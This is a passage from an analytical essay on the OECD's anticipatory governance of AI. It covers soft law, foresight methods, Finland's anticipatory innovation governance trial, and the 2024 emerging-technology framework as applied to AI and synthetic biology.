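# Anticipatory governance and strategic foresight in the OECD's approach to AI

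## Why the OECD plans for several AI futures

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an international organisation of 38 countries, most of them rich democracies. It has worked on artificial intelligence since 2016, and many governments draw on its definitions and advice when they write AI rules. The OECD uses strategic foresight, a structured way of exploring several plausible futures to prepare for them, instead of basing its advice on a forecast of how AI will develop. Its wider aim is anticipatory governance, which means building the capacity to identify and shape a technology's effects before they become fixed.

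### Influence without law

The OECD dates from 1961. Its governing body is the Council, where every member government has a seat. The Council can pass Decisions, which bind the members, but it rarely does. It acts by unanimity, but a government can abstain without blocking an act, and the act then does not apply to it. Members who disagree therefore usually abstain instead of voting no, according to *The Legal Effects of the OECD Commentary as a Non Binding Recommendation* (2003).

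The OECD exerts most of its influence without legally binding rules. *An Anticipatory Framework for the Governance of Emerging Technology*, a presentation by an OECD official (Winickoff, 2023), lists the organisation's functions as research, convening and "soft law", meaning standards that governments accept without a legal duty to follow them. The main form of soft law is the Recommendation, which the OECD Council adopts. Countries that sign up, which can include non-members, make a political commitment to do their utmost to carry it out. The OECD applies some pressure by reviewing what countries have done and by requiring any country that wants to join to show that it complies.

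The OECD's central text on AI is its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It contains five principles for everyone who develops or uses AI and five recommendations for governments. A group of more than 50 experts met four times to work out its content, a committee of national officials approved a draft, and ministers adopted it in May 2019. A month later, the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed a set of principles drawn from it. By its 2024 revision, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed it, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reports that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use the OECD's definition of an AI system in their legislation, regulation or guidance. Although the Recommendation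 is not legally binding, its wording can therefore become part of binding law.

A committee-approved report carries less weight. OECD staff write it, national delegates comment, and a committee of government officials agrees to release it. *Steering AI's Future*, which applies a general OECD framework for emerging technologies to AI, is a report of this type. The Digital Policy Committee approved it in December 2024, which means that governments accepted its publication but did not promise to take any action.

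Working papers rank lowest. *Harnessing the power of AI and emerging technologies* explains that the OECD's science directorate uses them to share early knowledge. The OECD's best-known foresight work on AI, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), is a working paper that sets out four scenarios for AI progress. A notice in its opening pages says it should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its members. A headline announcing that "the OECD expects" AI to overtake people by 2030 would therefore be wrong, both because the view belongs to six staff authors and because they called that outcome plausible without saying how likely it was.

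### Who does the work

Three teams, which work in different ways, appear throughout the OECD's work on AI futures. One of them, the Strategic Foresight Unit, covers all policy fields. Its members Cass-Beggs, Markle and colleagues describe its job as helping the rest of the OECD identify possible disruptions and consider what they would mean for policy. The unit drafted the 2026 scenarios with staff from the AI division.

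The Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI), part of the Public Governance Directorate, studies how administrations work. It developed anticipatory innovation governance, a model of how a public administration can explore possible futures and then act on them through experiments. OPSI criticizes ordinary foresight for too often ending with a report.

The third team, the Division for AI and Emerging Digital Technologies, is part of the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation. It manages the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, an online hub with a database of national AI policies, and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative that partnered with the OECD in 2024. It is the closest of the three teams to the AI Recommendation and the officials who negotiate over it.

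In July 2023, the OECD announced its Expert Group on AI Futures, which advises on possible long-term developments. A year later, the group had more than 65 members, and its co-chairs were the computer scientist Stuart Russell, IBM's Francesca Rossi and Michael Schönstein of the German Federal Chancellery.

### Foresight before AI

The OECD was exploring alternative futures long before it had an AI policy. In 1975 it created a research committee called Interfutures, whose project ran from 1976 to 1979. In *The future of the Western world* (2019), the historian Jenny Andersson argues that the OECD wanted the project to provide an alternative to two radical visions of the early 1970s. One was the New International Economic Order, a demand by developing countries for a larger share in the world economy. The other was *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 Club of Rome report on the physical limits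 to economic expansion. Wilkinson, writing from inside the organisation in *The Role of the OECD in International Foresight*, agrees at least that the final Interfutures report refuted some of the Club of Rome's arguments.

If Andersson is right, Interfutures was not a neutral survey of what might happen. Somebody chooses which futures to include in a set of scenarios, and that choice can serve a purpose, whether the scenarios are about AI or about oil and growth.

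In 1990 the OECD set up a permanent International Futures Programme to look for emerging sectors that its members should pay attention to. According to the OECD's *International Futures Programme (IFP) publications and studies*, the subjects ranged from air transport and the future of families to satellites and the ocean economy. Some of these studies grew into lasting areas of OECD work. The organisation first took up AI in 2016, at a Technology Foresight Forum.

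### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Whether forecasting makes sense depends on what kind of ignorance a government faces. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and have good figures for how often each occurs. For example, if a hospital buys an AI system to read X-rays, and the developer has tested it on many thousands of cases like the hospital's own, the hospital can estimate how many fractures the system will miss in a year and arrange second readings accordingly.

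The speed of AI progress up to 2030 is uncertain in the sense that people can describe the possible outcomes but have no probabilities they trust. Hobbs and colleagues could describe in some detail what a stall or an acceleration would look like, but the experts they consulted had low confidence in their own ability to predict the rate of progress.

Deep uncertainty is worse because the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its outcomes are or how to value them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with human-level or greater intelligence across a broad range of contexts, is a good example. The Expert Group on AI Futures discussed AGI at a June 2024 meeting, according to the OECD's (2024) summary. Several members wanted a line of work devoted to AGI and asked what governments should do if it arrived by 2027 or sooner, while others thought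 the subject already got too much attention. Members also disagreed about whether AGI was a coherent idea, whether anyone would build it and by what path. One said that large technology companies often drive the discussion to help secure funding.

AI systems have improved a great deal since that meeting, so some doubts about what they could do now look mistaken. But better test scores do not settle the argument over what would count as AGI and whether to welcome it.

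The three conditions call for different methods. A ministry facing a risk can multiply costs by probabilities and compare the results. Under deep uncertainty, the same calculation needs numbers that many of the people involved will reject. The boundaries between the conditions are not sharp, and one technology can fall under more than one of them. For example, the error rate of the X-ray system is a risk, but its effect on radiologists' skills after ten years of relying on it is at least an uncertainty.

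### Two problems of timing

Governments also have to decide when to act. David Collingridge argued in 1980 that a technology is easy to steer only before its effects are known, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. According to Winickoff, a government that acts early may regulate the wrong thing or hold back useful innovation for no benefit, but if it waits, the technology becomes part of how people live and work, and changing course is slow and expensive.

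Online platforms went through both stages. According to the OECD's *Anticipatory innovation*, a chapter on OPSI's approach, cheap satellite positioning and mobile devices made peer-to-peer platforms possible, and their effects on housing, social security and tax took years to understand. By then many drivers, landlords and customers had an interest in keeping things as they were.

Foresight is supposed to ease the dilemma. The OECD's *AI's potential futures*, a summary of the expert group's findings, argues that it helps policymakers see where and when to intervene, before trends become difficult or impossible to reverse. This seems right, but a scenario contains no new facts about what a technology will do. It gives officials a list of effects to look out for and a reason to keep some options open, but not the evidence a minister would want before imposing costs on an industry today.

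The pacing problem is that law changes more slowly than technology. It would remain even if governments knew what to do, because consulting, drafting and voting take time. The OECD's *Strategic Foresight for Better Policies* (2019), a guide for senior officials, warned that change may outpace policy processes that were not designed for such speed.

The OECD's own AI Recommendation shows the problem in a mild form. The Council adopted it in 2019, before ChatGPT brought generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) to a mass public in November 2022. The Council updated the definition of an AI system a year later, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI, and revised the wider text in May 2024. That is quick for an international body, and a Recommendation is easier to update than a law because no parliament has to pass it.

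The next formal report on whether the text is still relevant is due by 2029, within five years of the revision, and later reports are due at least once every ten years. The scenarios of Hobbs and colleagues end in 2030 and range from a plateau near the level of late 2025 to systems that broadly surpass human abilities. Any of them could unfold within little more than one review period. The Council can act sooner, as it did in 2023, but someone has to notice in time that action is needed.

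### Foresight and forecasting

Forecasting means estimating how likely particular future events are, in a form that someone can score later. Foresight produces scenarios, coherent accounts of plausible futures that officials use to test their plans. The OECD's 2019 guide overstates the contrast by describing forecasting as an attempt to predict a single correct version of the future. Good forecasters give probabilities for several outcomes, as the chapter on anticipatory innovation acknowledges.

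That chapter has better objections. It quotes Pierre Wack, who helped develop scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they are usually right, so people come to rely on them, and then the forecasts fail during big shifts, when they matter most. According to the chapter, Shell's scenarios helped its managers prepare for the 1973 oil crisis, but one famous success is little evidence of how often scenarios help.

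Another objection is that a forecast can be scored only if its question is narrow. The chapter's example, which draws on the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, is the probability that a country will suffer a violent coup within two years. An AI equivalent would be whether some system passes a named test by a named date. Anyone can check the answer afterwards, but it tells a labour ministry very little about what to do for displaced workers. Answers to the broad questions the ministry does care about can't be scored, so a foresight team gets much less correction from events than a forecaster does.

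The chapter also points out that people misread probabilities by taking the middle of a range for the real future and dismissing the ends. But readers of scenarios seem likely to make the same mistake. Someone given four futures in order of speed may well settle on one of the two in the middle.

The OECD's standard explanation for working with several futures, reproduced by Perset and colleagues, is that there are no hard facts about the future and the evidence is always incomplete. The aim is therefore to broaden the range of developments that policymakers consider, not to predict the future correctly. Joshua Polchar, then an OECD foresight analyst, said in Mechanical Dolphin's *Interview with Joshua Polchar, OECD* (2020) that the stories in scenarios "aren't true, but you can still learn something from them."

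Considering several futures mostly reveals where a plan depends on an unstated assumption. Suppose a government pays to retrain office workers as supervisors of AI systems. The scheme looks sensible if those systems continue to need close human direction. If they come to need much less, the government will have trained people for jobs that are disappearing. An official can find this weakness without knowing which future is more likely, and can then look for a cheap adjustment.

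The OECD probably also has an institutional reason to plan for several futures. It works by agreement among 38 governments, which would struggle to approve a single forecast for AI because of what the forecast would imply for industry and defence. They can more easily agree on a set of possible futures. Wilkinson comes close to making this point when she argues that alternative futures let policymakers learn from their disagreements, since a world with many centres of power has no single view even of the present.

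In practice the OECD uses the two methods together. By Wilkinson's account, it has combined economic forecasting with more open thinking about the future since the mid-1970s. Hobbs and colleagues extended past trends in AI performance to help make their scenarios concrete. In 2024 the Strategic Foresight Unit also prepared an exercise with the forecasting company Hypermind to put probabilities on the benefits and risks that the Expert Group on AI Futures had identified. It planned to compare the experts' estimates with those of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate forecasts who need not know much about AI. The unit presented the exercise as an experiment to find out whether such estimates would be useful in governing AI.

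## Finland's trial of anticipatory innovation governance

Between August 2020 and June 2022, OPSI tried out anticipatory innovation governance, its model for turning foresight into action, with the Finnish government. Finland has one of the world's most developed foresight systems, but the OECD found that it had little effect on decisions or budgets. Although the trial was not about AI, it matters for AI policy because AI scenarios have to pass through the same kinds of ministries and budget rounds as any others.

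### From foresight to experiment

The OECD's *Anticipatory Innovation Governance*, an excerpt from a 2020 working paper by Piret Tõnurist and Angela Hanson, distinguishes three ideas. Anticipation means creating knowledge about possible futures. Anticipatory innovation means acting on that knowledge by putting something new into practice. Anticipatory innovation governance is an administration's capacity to do this continuously, as part of its ordinary work.

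"Innovation" here means a change that is new to its setting, has been implemented and shifts public value, roughly the benefits and rights that citizens and governments agree a society should have. A report on the future of work would not count, because nothing has been implemented. The OECD's *Public Sector Innovation Facets* (2021) also distinguishes anticipatory innovation, which deals with issues that are still taking shape, from three more familiar kinds. These aim to run existing services better, to reach a fixed goal such as a large cut in emissions within a decade, or to adapt to changes that have already happened, as when ministries began to use social media. The brief's example of anticipatory innovation is a sandbox (a supervised trial) for exploring how AI would affect health services.

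Officials begin by deciding which futures they want to reach or avoid. They then run an experiment in real conditions, ideally with some of the people the eventual policy would affect. The results may lead them to change the policy or reconsider which future they want. OPSI insists on experiments because foresight can suggest what to prepare for but can't show whether a particular response will work.

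This is a good reason, but it applies best to things that a government can try on a small scale and then undo. From a trial in two hospitals, a government can learn a lot about how doctors use an AI system, but not much about a labour market in which every employer has one.

The model has twelve mechanisms in two groups. Agency is officials' ability to explore and experiment, which depends on their tools, skills and resources. The authorising environment is the system around them that gives their work a mandate and legitimacy, and creates demand for the results.

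| Agency | Authorising environment |
|---|---|
| Exploring alternatives, including some that conflict with current strategy | Dealing with vested interests and biases about the future |
| Data that reveal signals of change in time | Public participation and debate about values |
| Sense-making, which means uncovering assumptions and interpreting trends | Networks with outside organisations and people |
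| Organisations with autonomy and resources | Legitimacy, or trust in the government and its experiments |
| Tools and methods | Evidence and evaluation, including the cost of missed opportunities |
| Institutions that leave room for testing | Learning loops that carry results back into policy |

Suppose a health agency wants to test an AI system that identifies patients at risk of a stroke. Its staff have agency if they can design a sound trial and have the time to run it. They still need permission to use patient records for a new purpose, money in next year's budget and a minister who will defend the trial if it goes badly. Without these, the trial probably won't happen, however skilled the staff are.

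The OECD calls the mechanisms heuristics and expects them to look different in every setting. This makes the model easy to apply but hard to prove wrong, because almost any weakness in an administration fits under one of the twelve headings.

### Why Finland

Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. The government prepares a Report on the Future every four years, and the committee drafts parliament's response. Sitra, an innovation fund that answers to parliament, has carried out foresight studies for decades. Since 2014 a National Foresight Network has brought together ministries, regions, companies and researchers, and it holds monthly meetings called Foresight Fridays.

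The Finnish government also knew from an OECD review in 2010 that foresight was not part of ordinary policymaking, and reviews in 2010 and 2015 had criticised the lack of cooperation between ministries. The government programme of 2019 promised experiments because ministers did not "imagine we know in advance what will work". Finland then asked the European Commission and the OECD for help, and the European Union paid for the project.

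The project's summary report, the OECD's *Anticipatory innovation governance* (2022), calls Finland an ideal test bed. It was certainly a good place to test whether strong foresight institutions are enough on their own, because a single clear failure can refute that idea. But Finland also has high trust in government and a civil service that welcomes outside criticism. The model might do much less for a country without those advantages, and a trial in one country can't show whether it would.

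### How the OECD assessed the system

*Towards an anticipatory innovation governance model in Finland* (Tõnurist, Hanson and Polchar, 2021) describes the first stage of the work. The team interviewed more than 50 people, mostly senior officials and policy experts but also some from the media and civil society. It then sorted the problems they raised into categories and counted the mentions of each. Procedural problems, such as the way budgets and laws are made, came up most often, with 125 mentions. Political problems had 83, a lack of resources 48, and individual failings such as fear of making mistakes 42.

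These numbers count how often people in the system complained about each problem, not how much damage it does. One interviewee could add several mentions to the same total.

The team next took its findings to ten workshops, most with 7 to 15 participants. After a presentation, participants anonymously rated each finding from 1 to 5. They agreed strongly with most findings, and agreement was weakest on the skills of individuals and organisations. Tõnurist and colleagues warn that the ratings are not statistically valid and say they used them to find disagreements worth discussing.

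The assessment's biggest weakness is that OPSI was testing its own model. Tõnurist and Hanson had written the working paper, and both then helped draft the Finnish reports, which arrange the findings under their twelve mechanisms. The OECD concluded in its summary that the mechanisms are a useful and relevant tool for analysing a government's capacity to anticipate. The faults that Finnish officials described are probably real, since earlier reviews had found many of the same ones. The conclusion about the model deserves less trust, because nobody compared the model with another way of diagnosing those faults.

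The assessment also had no comparison country. Officials in most governments complain about rigid budgets and rivalry between ministries, even in governments that do hardly any foresight. Finland may still make better decisions than it would without its foresight institutions. Tõnurist and colleagues note that it was especially successful in acting early against Covid-19, for example, but the assessment could not show whether foresight contributed.

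### The impact gap

OPSI uses the term "impact gap" for the failure to use high-quality knowledge about the future in policy, strategy and innovation. Most of the interviewees and workshop participants strongly agreed that Finland had a significant impact gap, and a 2020 Finnish review of the foresight system had also reported one. Many people inside the government saw foresight and innovation as "side-of-the-desk activities", something to do when the real work was finished.

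Timing was part of the trouble. One senior official took part in a foresight exercise with the ministry's leaders, but the material took a long time to come back in a usable form. By then "the strategy process had its own life", and people had returned to their own sectors' priorities.

The budget calendar makes this worse. Finnish elections normally take place in April, and a new coalition forms at the end of May at the earliest. It must agree on a four-year programme and then goes almost straight into budget talks with the ministries in August. The budget proposal is due in September. One interviewee recalled that the plan for carrying out the programme came only in October, and thought even this was too rushed for ministries to work out how they would meet the less clear goals. Most interviewees thought budget pressure left little room to consider alternatives. The parties are reluctant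 to reopen a deal once they have made it, so a scenario delivered a few months late may not be considered for years.

Finland also has little money to reallocate. Experts interviewed by the team said that about two-thirds of the budget consists of transfers fixed by law. The rest is allocated by organisation rather than by problem, which suits a ministry with a clear task but not an issue that several ministries share. For several years, Finland had discussed "phenomenon-based" budgeting, which would group spending by problem. Interviewees said that the idea was common in strategy documents but did not yet work in practice.

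One interviewee said that when people started returning to Finland from abroad during the pandemic, no authority had taken responsibility for questioning them at Helsinki airport or quarantining them. Four or five ministries, several cities and the airport were all involved, and they blamed one another.

The foresight had weaknesses. The Prime Minister's Office began preparing Covid-19 scenarios in 2020, but leaders took months to approve sharing them, and the public version appeared only in April 2021. The three scenarios differed mainly in when Finland and the rest of the world would bring the epidemic under control. Interviewees also complained of "foresight by number", a preference for likely futures that fit existing plans. Senior decision makers said the work rarely surprised them. Tõnurist and colleagues point out that this criticism tends to come from people who hesitate to publish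 radical ideas.

Foresight experts felt that leaders ignored them, while leaders felt that the experts had not asked them what they needed. Some leaders did not know that certain reports existed. Only 11% of the interviewees had personal experience with scenarios and 4% with horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change. Yet in the 2020 review's survey, 65% of Finnish public organisations said that they used alternative scenarios. The interview figures describe individuals while the survey figure describes organisations, and the survey had a response rate of only 44%. Still, the figures fit the complaint that foresight happens in narrow circles, since an organisation can use scenarios when only a few of its staff have worked with one.

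The OECD blames both a lack of skills and a lack of demand. Skills surely matter, but the evidence that timing and money are causes seems stronger, and training can't fix either. For example, if a budget round closes before the scenarios are ready, officials can't use them in that round, however well they understand them.

### Four pilots

From October 2021 to April 2022, OPSI worked with Finnish taskforces on four pilot cases.

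The pilot on continuous learning dealt with how adults keep their skills up to date as automation and other trends change their jobs. Group interviews with 21 people from government, education and labour market organisations showed that Finland regularly produced forecasts and scenarios about skills, but these were scattered, and neither policymakers nor course planners used them systematically. The pilot proposed a "bipedal" system, in which one group of bodies would coordinate decisions and another would gather and interpret information about the future. The interviews also revealed confusion about who should pay for adult learning. The taskforce set that problem aside to concentrate on coordination and information, which is unfortunate because much of the impact gap stemmed from funding problems.

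Another pilot dealt with carbon neutrality, which Finland aims to reach by 2035. The OECD found that the country's detailed climate plans did not deal systematically with uncertainty, for instance about energy imports or how well the planned measures would work. Officials in charge of fiscal policy relied heavily on quantitative models and had little experience with other foresight methods. The OECD recommended clearer responsibilities and a way of holding officials accountable for inaction.

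For child well-being, the taskforce looked at Finland's first National Child Strategy, published in 2021 as the country was moving health and social services to new regional authorities. The various bodies had no agreed definition of child well-being, and new governments tended to start programmes without looking at what their predecessors had achieved. The proposals included a few measurable goals common to all levels of government, and regular meetings where organisations that don't normally talk would tell each other about early signs of change.

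The remaining pilot brought politicians and senior officials together for structured dialogues about how to work on long-term issues. Participants described declining trust and media coverage that punishes any admission of uncertainty. They also had very few chances to discuss the future together except in the hurried weeks when a government forms. After sessions with officials from Scotland, Ireland and the Spanish province of Gipuzkoa, the OECD suggested a neutral facilitator and a set process for politicians and officials to get to know each other at the start of each term.

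Apart from these dialogues, the pilots mostly produced analysis and proposals. The summary does not describe any new service or budget rule that a taskforce put into operation and then measured. By OPSI's definition, this was closer to anticipation than to anticipatory innovation, which requires implementation. Seven months was probably too short for much more. As a result, the trial tested the model as a way of finding problems but hardly as a way of solving them.

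### The proposed remedies

The OECD made dozens of suggestions and assigned many to particular institutions. The Prime Minister's Office and the Ministry of Finance would set up a standing group of senior leaders to discuss emerging issues, with the power and money to commission studies and pilots. They would also keep a record of long-term reforms, so that each new government could learn from the last. The Ministry of Finance would test budgets organised around problems that span ministries, and train officials to produce and use foresight.

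One of the more radical ideas was a "right to challenge". A public body or official could apply for an exemption from an existing rule or strategy by showing how it would help them find a better way to serve the public. The Ministry of Justice would look into how to create this right. In the model's terms, the right would change the authorising environment, since it would let people try things that the current rules forbid.

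The summary acknowledges that Finland or its outside partners had already made many of its suggestions. This is awkward because it means that advice about the impact gap is also subject to that gap. If Finland had failed to act on the same ideas earlier, it needed to know why, and a longer list of ideas would not explain that.

The summary came out in June 2022, as the project was ending, which was too early to include the remedies Finland later adopted. In the foreword, Juha Majanen, the top civil servant at the Ministry of Finance, called the report one milestone and said that the workshops, interviews and cases had been crucial to developing the ministry's thinking. He did not commit the government to any specific remedy. The full report, the OECD's *Anticipatory Innovation Governance Model in Finland* (2022), followed in October.

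Where Finland later did what the OECD had suggested, the trial may not have been the cause. For example, the OECD's final recommendations included using upcoming pilots of child budgeting, which shows how much public money goes to children, to direct money towards shared goals. The government had decided to pilot child budgeting in its 2022 budget before those recommendations were issued.

The OECD suggested that the State Audit Office track foresight from the first scenario to the final policy, recording which signals and scenarios officials considered, which ones they ignored and why, and what resulted from the ones they used. Such an audit would show whether anyone was using foresight, though it would not prove that foresight improves decisions.

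## The 2024 framework for emerging technologies and its application to AI

OPSI's model, which it tried out in Finland, deals with how an administration works, whatever the subject. The OECD's science directorate developed a separate approach that starts from the technology. The *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) covers AI, quantum technologies, neurotechnology, advanced materials and synthetic biology (the engineering of living systems). It contains 22 "key actions" under five headings. When OECD staff applied it to AI a year later, they mostly listed work that was already under way.

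### Who wrote it and what ministers did with it

The framework grew out of a chapter in the OECD's science and technology outlook (OECD, 2023), which collected design criteria and tools for such a framework. Staff then worked on it for the Committee for Scientific and Technological Policy, where governments co-operate on science policy. The draft that Winickoff presented in 2023 drew on three existing Recommendations, on AI, neurotechnology and agile regulation. One of its five lines of action was the role of the private sector. The final version covers that role under agile regulation and gives international co-operation its own heading.

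Science ministers and other representatives met at the OECD in Paris on 23 and 24 April 2024. Accounts differ on whether they "endorsed" or "welcomed" the framework. The news outlet Science|Business reported that they had "endorsed" it, and the OECD used the same word in a 2026 paper on synthetic biology. But the ministers adopted the OECD's *Declaration on Transformative Science, Technology and Innovation Policies* (2024), not the framework itself, and in the Declaration they "welcome" the framework. The OECD's press release from the day of the meeting, *Transformative policies and anticipatory governance are key to optimising benefits* (2024), also uses "welcomed".

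The verb matters because the Declaration uses "commit" for what the ministers promised to do, such as making their science and innovation agendas more anticipatory "as appropriate" and promoting foresight systems. These promises are close to the framework's aims, but the ministers did not commit to following the framework itself. The Declaration came from 44 countries, 37 of them OECD members, and the European Union. China sent representatives below the rank of minister and did not join the Declaration.

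The Declaration does not name AI, and the press release singled out neurotechnology, synthetic biology and quantum technology. However, Science|Business reported that the sudden arrival of generative AI, which few if any governments had foreseen, was a background concern at the meeting. The framework cites the release of generative AI as evidence that governments need to anticipate more.

### What a government would do differently

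The OECD wants governments to move from managing a technology's risks to "getting ahead" of its development. This means trying to influence research agendas, funding, technology roadmaps and engineers' codes of practice, all of which exist before there is a product to regulate.

Suppose a government wants AI tutors in its state schools. Without the framework, the education ministry might pay for some development, buy a product and leave any problems to the regulators. Each of the framework's five elements would change part of that approach.

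Guiding values include foundational values, such as human rights and safety, and values specific to a technology, such as explainability in AI. The framework starts from the values that liberal democracies share. A government that followed it would hold a public debate about which values matter most for the technology, then build them into research funding, design and regulation. Before paying for an AI tutor, for example, an education ministry would decide how much the tutor may record about each child and put that limit in the contract.

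However, values often conflict. For example, an AI tutor that stores every mistake a child has made can probably teach better, but its operator then holds a detailed record of that child. The OECD recommends a deliberative process for setting priorities but does not prescribe the result, so two governments could follow its advice and reach opposite decisions.

Strategic intelligence is usable knowledge about where a technology may go and what its effects might be. The framework recommends three steps. Officials first scan for weak signals of technologies that may become important. They then diagnose each technology along six dimensions to judge how much concern it deserves and whether the time is right to intervene. Finally, they appraise its risks and possible futures with a wider group of experts and the public.

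In the scan, officials might find that pupils already use chatbots for their homework. In the diagnosis, they would establish whether the practice was settled enough to justify rules, and in the appraisal they would explore what might happen to teachers' jobs and children's reading in several futures. A government would do all this routinely, instead of commissioning a study once a technology is in the news. Diagnosis seems the most useful step because it gives officials a reasoned basis for leaving a technology alone for now.

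The tools suit different stages of policymaking. A later OECD primer on them, which SwissCore's *Governance of Emerging Technologies* summarises, rates horizon scanning and the automated analysis of patents and scientific articles as highly relevant when officials are defining a problem, but of limited use when they are designing the policy. It rates foresight and technology assessment (a structured study of a technology's wider effects) as more helpful at the design stage.

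Under the framework, the education ministry would engage stakeholders early, asking parents, teachers and pupils what they wanted from AI tutors, if anything, while the strategy was still open. Many ministries consult the public later, on a draft. The education ministry would use the six dimensions from the diagnosis to help decide how many people to involve and how deeply. It would also fund research teams that include social scientists as well as engineers, and set up "collaborative platforms" with companies and civil society.

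The OECD warns that vocal vested interests may dominate an engagement process. This is a real danger, since companies that sell tutoring software can spare more staff for it than a parents' group can. But none of the five key actions on engagement includes a safeguard, such as a limit on industry seats or funding for groups that can't afford to take part.

Under agile regulation, the government would reassess its rules in regular cycles and try out products in regulatory sandboxes. It would also set outcomes where it might otherwise prescribe methods. For example, a rule could require that AI tutors not leave weak readers further behind, and let each company work out how to achieve this. The OECD considers outcome-based rules especially suitable for new fields with little evidence.

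A regulator can only enforce outcomes it can measure, but Perset and colleagues point out that agreed metrics for the explainability, transparency, privacy and safety of AI may not exist yet. Without them, a rule about outcomes may be harder to apply than a crude rule about methods.

The "agile regulation" heading also covers voluntary measures, including principles, technical standards and codes of conduct. The OECD presents these as a complement to public governance, but a government could carry out several of the key actions under this heading without regulating.

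Under the framework, countries would start co-operating before each had written its own rules. For example, education ministries might agree on a common test of whether an AI tutor helps pupils learn, so that a company would not have to prove it separately in every country. The framework recommends sharing evidence in this way, conducting joint research, and developing international principles and standards.

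The framework also warns, in a passage quoted by Science|Business, that "deepening competition" between countries may put "downward pressure" on controls. Common standards relieve this pressure only if the main competitors accept them. China may be reluctant to accept a framework that starts from the values of liberal democracies, although it did welcome the G20's version of the OECD's AI principles.

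### *Steering AI's Future*

The framework leaves others to work out what its five elements mean for a given technology. In a later summary of the framework, the OECD suggests that because AI already has governance principles and regulation is in development, the task may be more a matter of filling gaps or improving co-ordination. An application to AI would therefore be most useful if it showed where the gaps were.

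According to its abstract, *Steering AI's Future* (Perset and colleagues, February 2025) "maps existing OECD and related initiatives in AI" to illustrate how the five elements apply.

| Element | Main examples in *Steering AI's Future* |
|---|---|
| Guiding values | The OECD's AI principles, its policy observatory and a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI |
| Strategic intelligence | The OECD's AI incident monitor and its Expert Group on AI Futures |
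| Stakeholder engagement | A blog, social media, public consultations, expert networks and the OECD's working party on AI |
| Agile regulation | Sandboxes in Norway, Singapore and Spain, risk-management standards and the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies |
| International co-operation | Work by the United Nations, the European Union, the G7, the OECD and others |

An official in a small ministry can use this map to learn which tools exist and where to find them, and the report also offers its lessons to people who work on other technologies. But the map makes the OECD's record look more complete than it is, because almost any activity can go under one of the headings. Under stakeholder engagement, the report counts a LinkedIn community of more than 30,000 members and the working party on AI governance, whose members are mostly national officials, though other groups take part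 as well. Neither is much like asking parents about AI tutors before writing a strategy.

The report omits or barely covers some of the framework's actions that would most change how an ordinary ministry works. Perset and colleagues do not diagnose AI along the six dimensions, so the report does not establish which uses of AI deserve the most concern or are ready for rules. Nor does it use such a diagnosis to work out whom governments should involve. It mentions repeated regulatory cycles and outcome-based rules in passing, but describes no AI law that a government has revised in such cycles or written around outcomes.

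The report identifies weaknesses, mainly in existing tools. The incident monitor relies on media reports, so it is probably incomplete. AI developers find it hard to tell which of the many tools for trustworthy AI work best. Regulators may lack the technical expertise to run a sandbox, and incompatible standards could raise companies' costs. In several cases the OECD was already working on a remedy. For example, it was developing a way for outsiders to submit incidents and a common framework for reporting them.

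Its most practical advice is for companies. Early in development, they should set limits on what a system is for, identify its most serious possible harms, design safeguards and talk to the people it may affect. They should also consider who will use the system and where, since facial recognition poses different risks in a region with widespread human rights abuses. The advice is sensible, but it applies an existing approach to AI. The OECD first adopted its guidelines for multinational companies in 1976, and two of its working parties were already considering how to adapt them to AI businesses.

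The boldest ideas for governments appear in a box of proposals from the Expert Group on AI Futures, which include clearer liability for harm caused by AI, possible bans on certain "red line" uses, and measures to reduce races between developers. Perset and colleagues conclude by calling for "continued collaboration and innovation", without specifying who should do what. They would have given governments new tasks if they had chosen two or three of the proposals and described what a justice ministry or a regulator should do about them.

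The OECD blog post *How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies* is closer to plain advice than the report it discusses. For instance, it recommends involving people "when they can still influence what happens next". Like the report, it does not assign tasks to anyone.

### The same framework for synthetic biology

In principle, the framework should lead to different advice for different technologies. The OECD expects the way the framework's elements apply to depend on a technology's stage of development and the kinds of concern it raises. Synthetic biology makes a good comparison with AI because some of its dangers are physical. Engineered organisms could damage an ecosystem, and wider access to DNA synthesis and automated laboratories could make misuse easier.

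The OECD's *Anticipatory governance for responsible innovation in synthetic biology* (Sarliève and García, May 2026) compares five types of national policy instrument: strategies, funding, regulation, public consultation and advisory bodies. It is a better test of the framework than the AI report because it examines what governments do.

The OECD paper found some encouraging practices, such as funding criteria that favour public-interest research in certain countries and experiments with sandboxes in others. But it also found that many governments put responsible innovation into their strategies without fully building it into their policies. Their capacity for strategic intelligence was fragmented, and they often engaged the public only occasionally. Regulators struggled with products that crossed sectors, so some responsibilities overlapped and others belonged to nobody. According to the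 paper, governments have enough policy instruments but have not made them work together.

*Steering AI's Future* has no comparable finding about national governments, probably because of the choice of material rather than the technology. Someone could survey national AI policies in the same way and might well find similar faults. The framework can therefore help researchers find gaps, provided they look at what governments have done as well as what the OECD offers them.

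The advice itself changes much less from one technology to the other. The synthetic biology paper ends up with five policy considerations, one for each element:

- research that reflects society's values and needs
- foresight and technology assessment as a regular part of policymaking
- continuous engagement with stakeholders
- adaptive regulation that keeps strong biosafety and biosecurity safeguards
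- closer international co-operation on risks that cross borders

Only the safeguards are particular to biology. With "AI safety" in their place, the list could have appeared in *Steering AI's Future*.

Studying the technology itself produces more specific advice. The OECD's *Synthetic biology, AI and automation* uses the framework as a guide and examines concrete cases of how these technologies are combining. It then gives policy options for each issue they raise, such as biosecurity, the supply of data and human oversight.

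The OECD could reply that similar advice is to be expected, because it argues for a general framework on the grounds that emerging technologies raise many of the same questions, such as how to govern products that fall under several regulators at once. That is a fair point about procedure. But a government also has to decide whether companies that sell synthetic DNA must screen their customers, or whether an AI developer may release a powerful model for anyone to download. The framework's five headings can help it organise the inquiry, but most of the answer has to come from outside the framework.

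### Who should act, by when, and who would check

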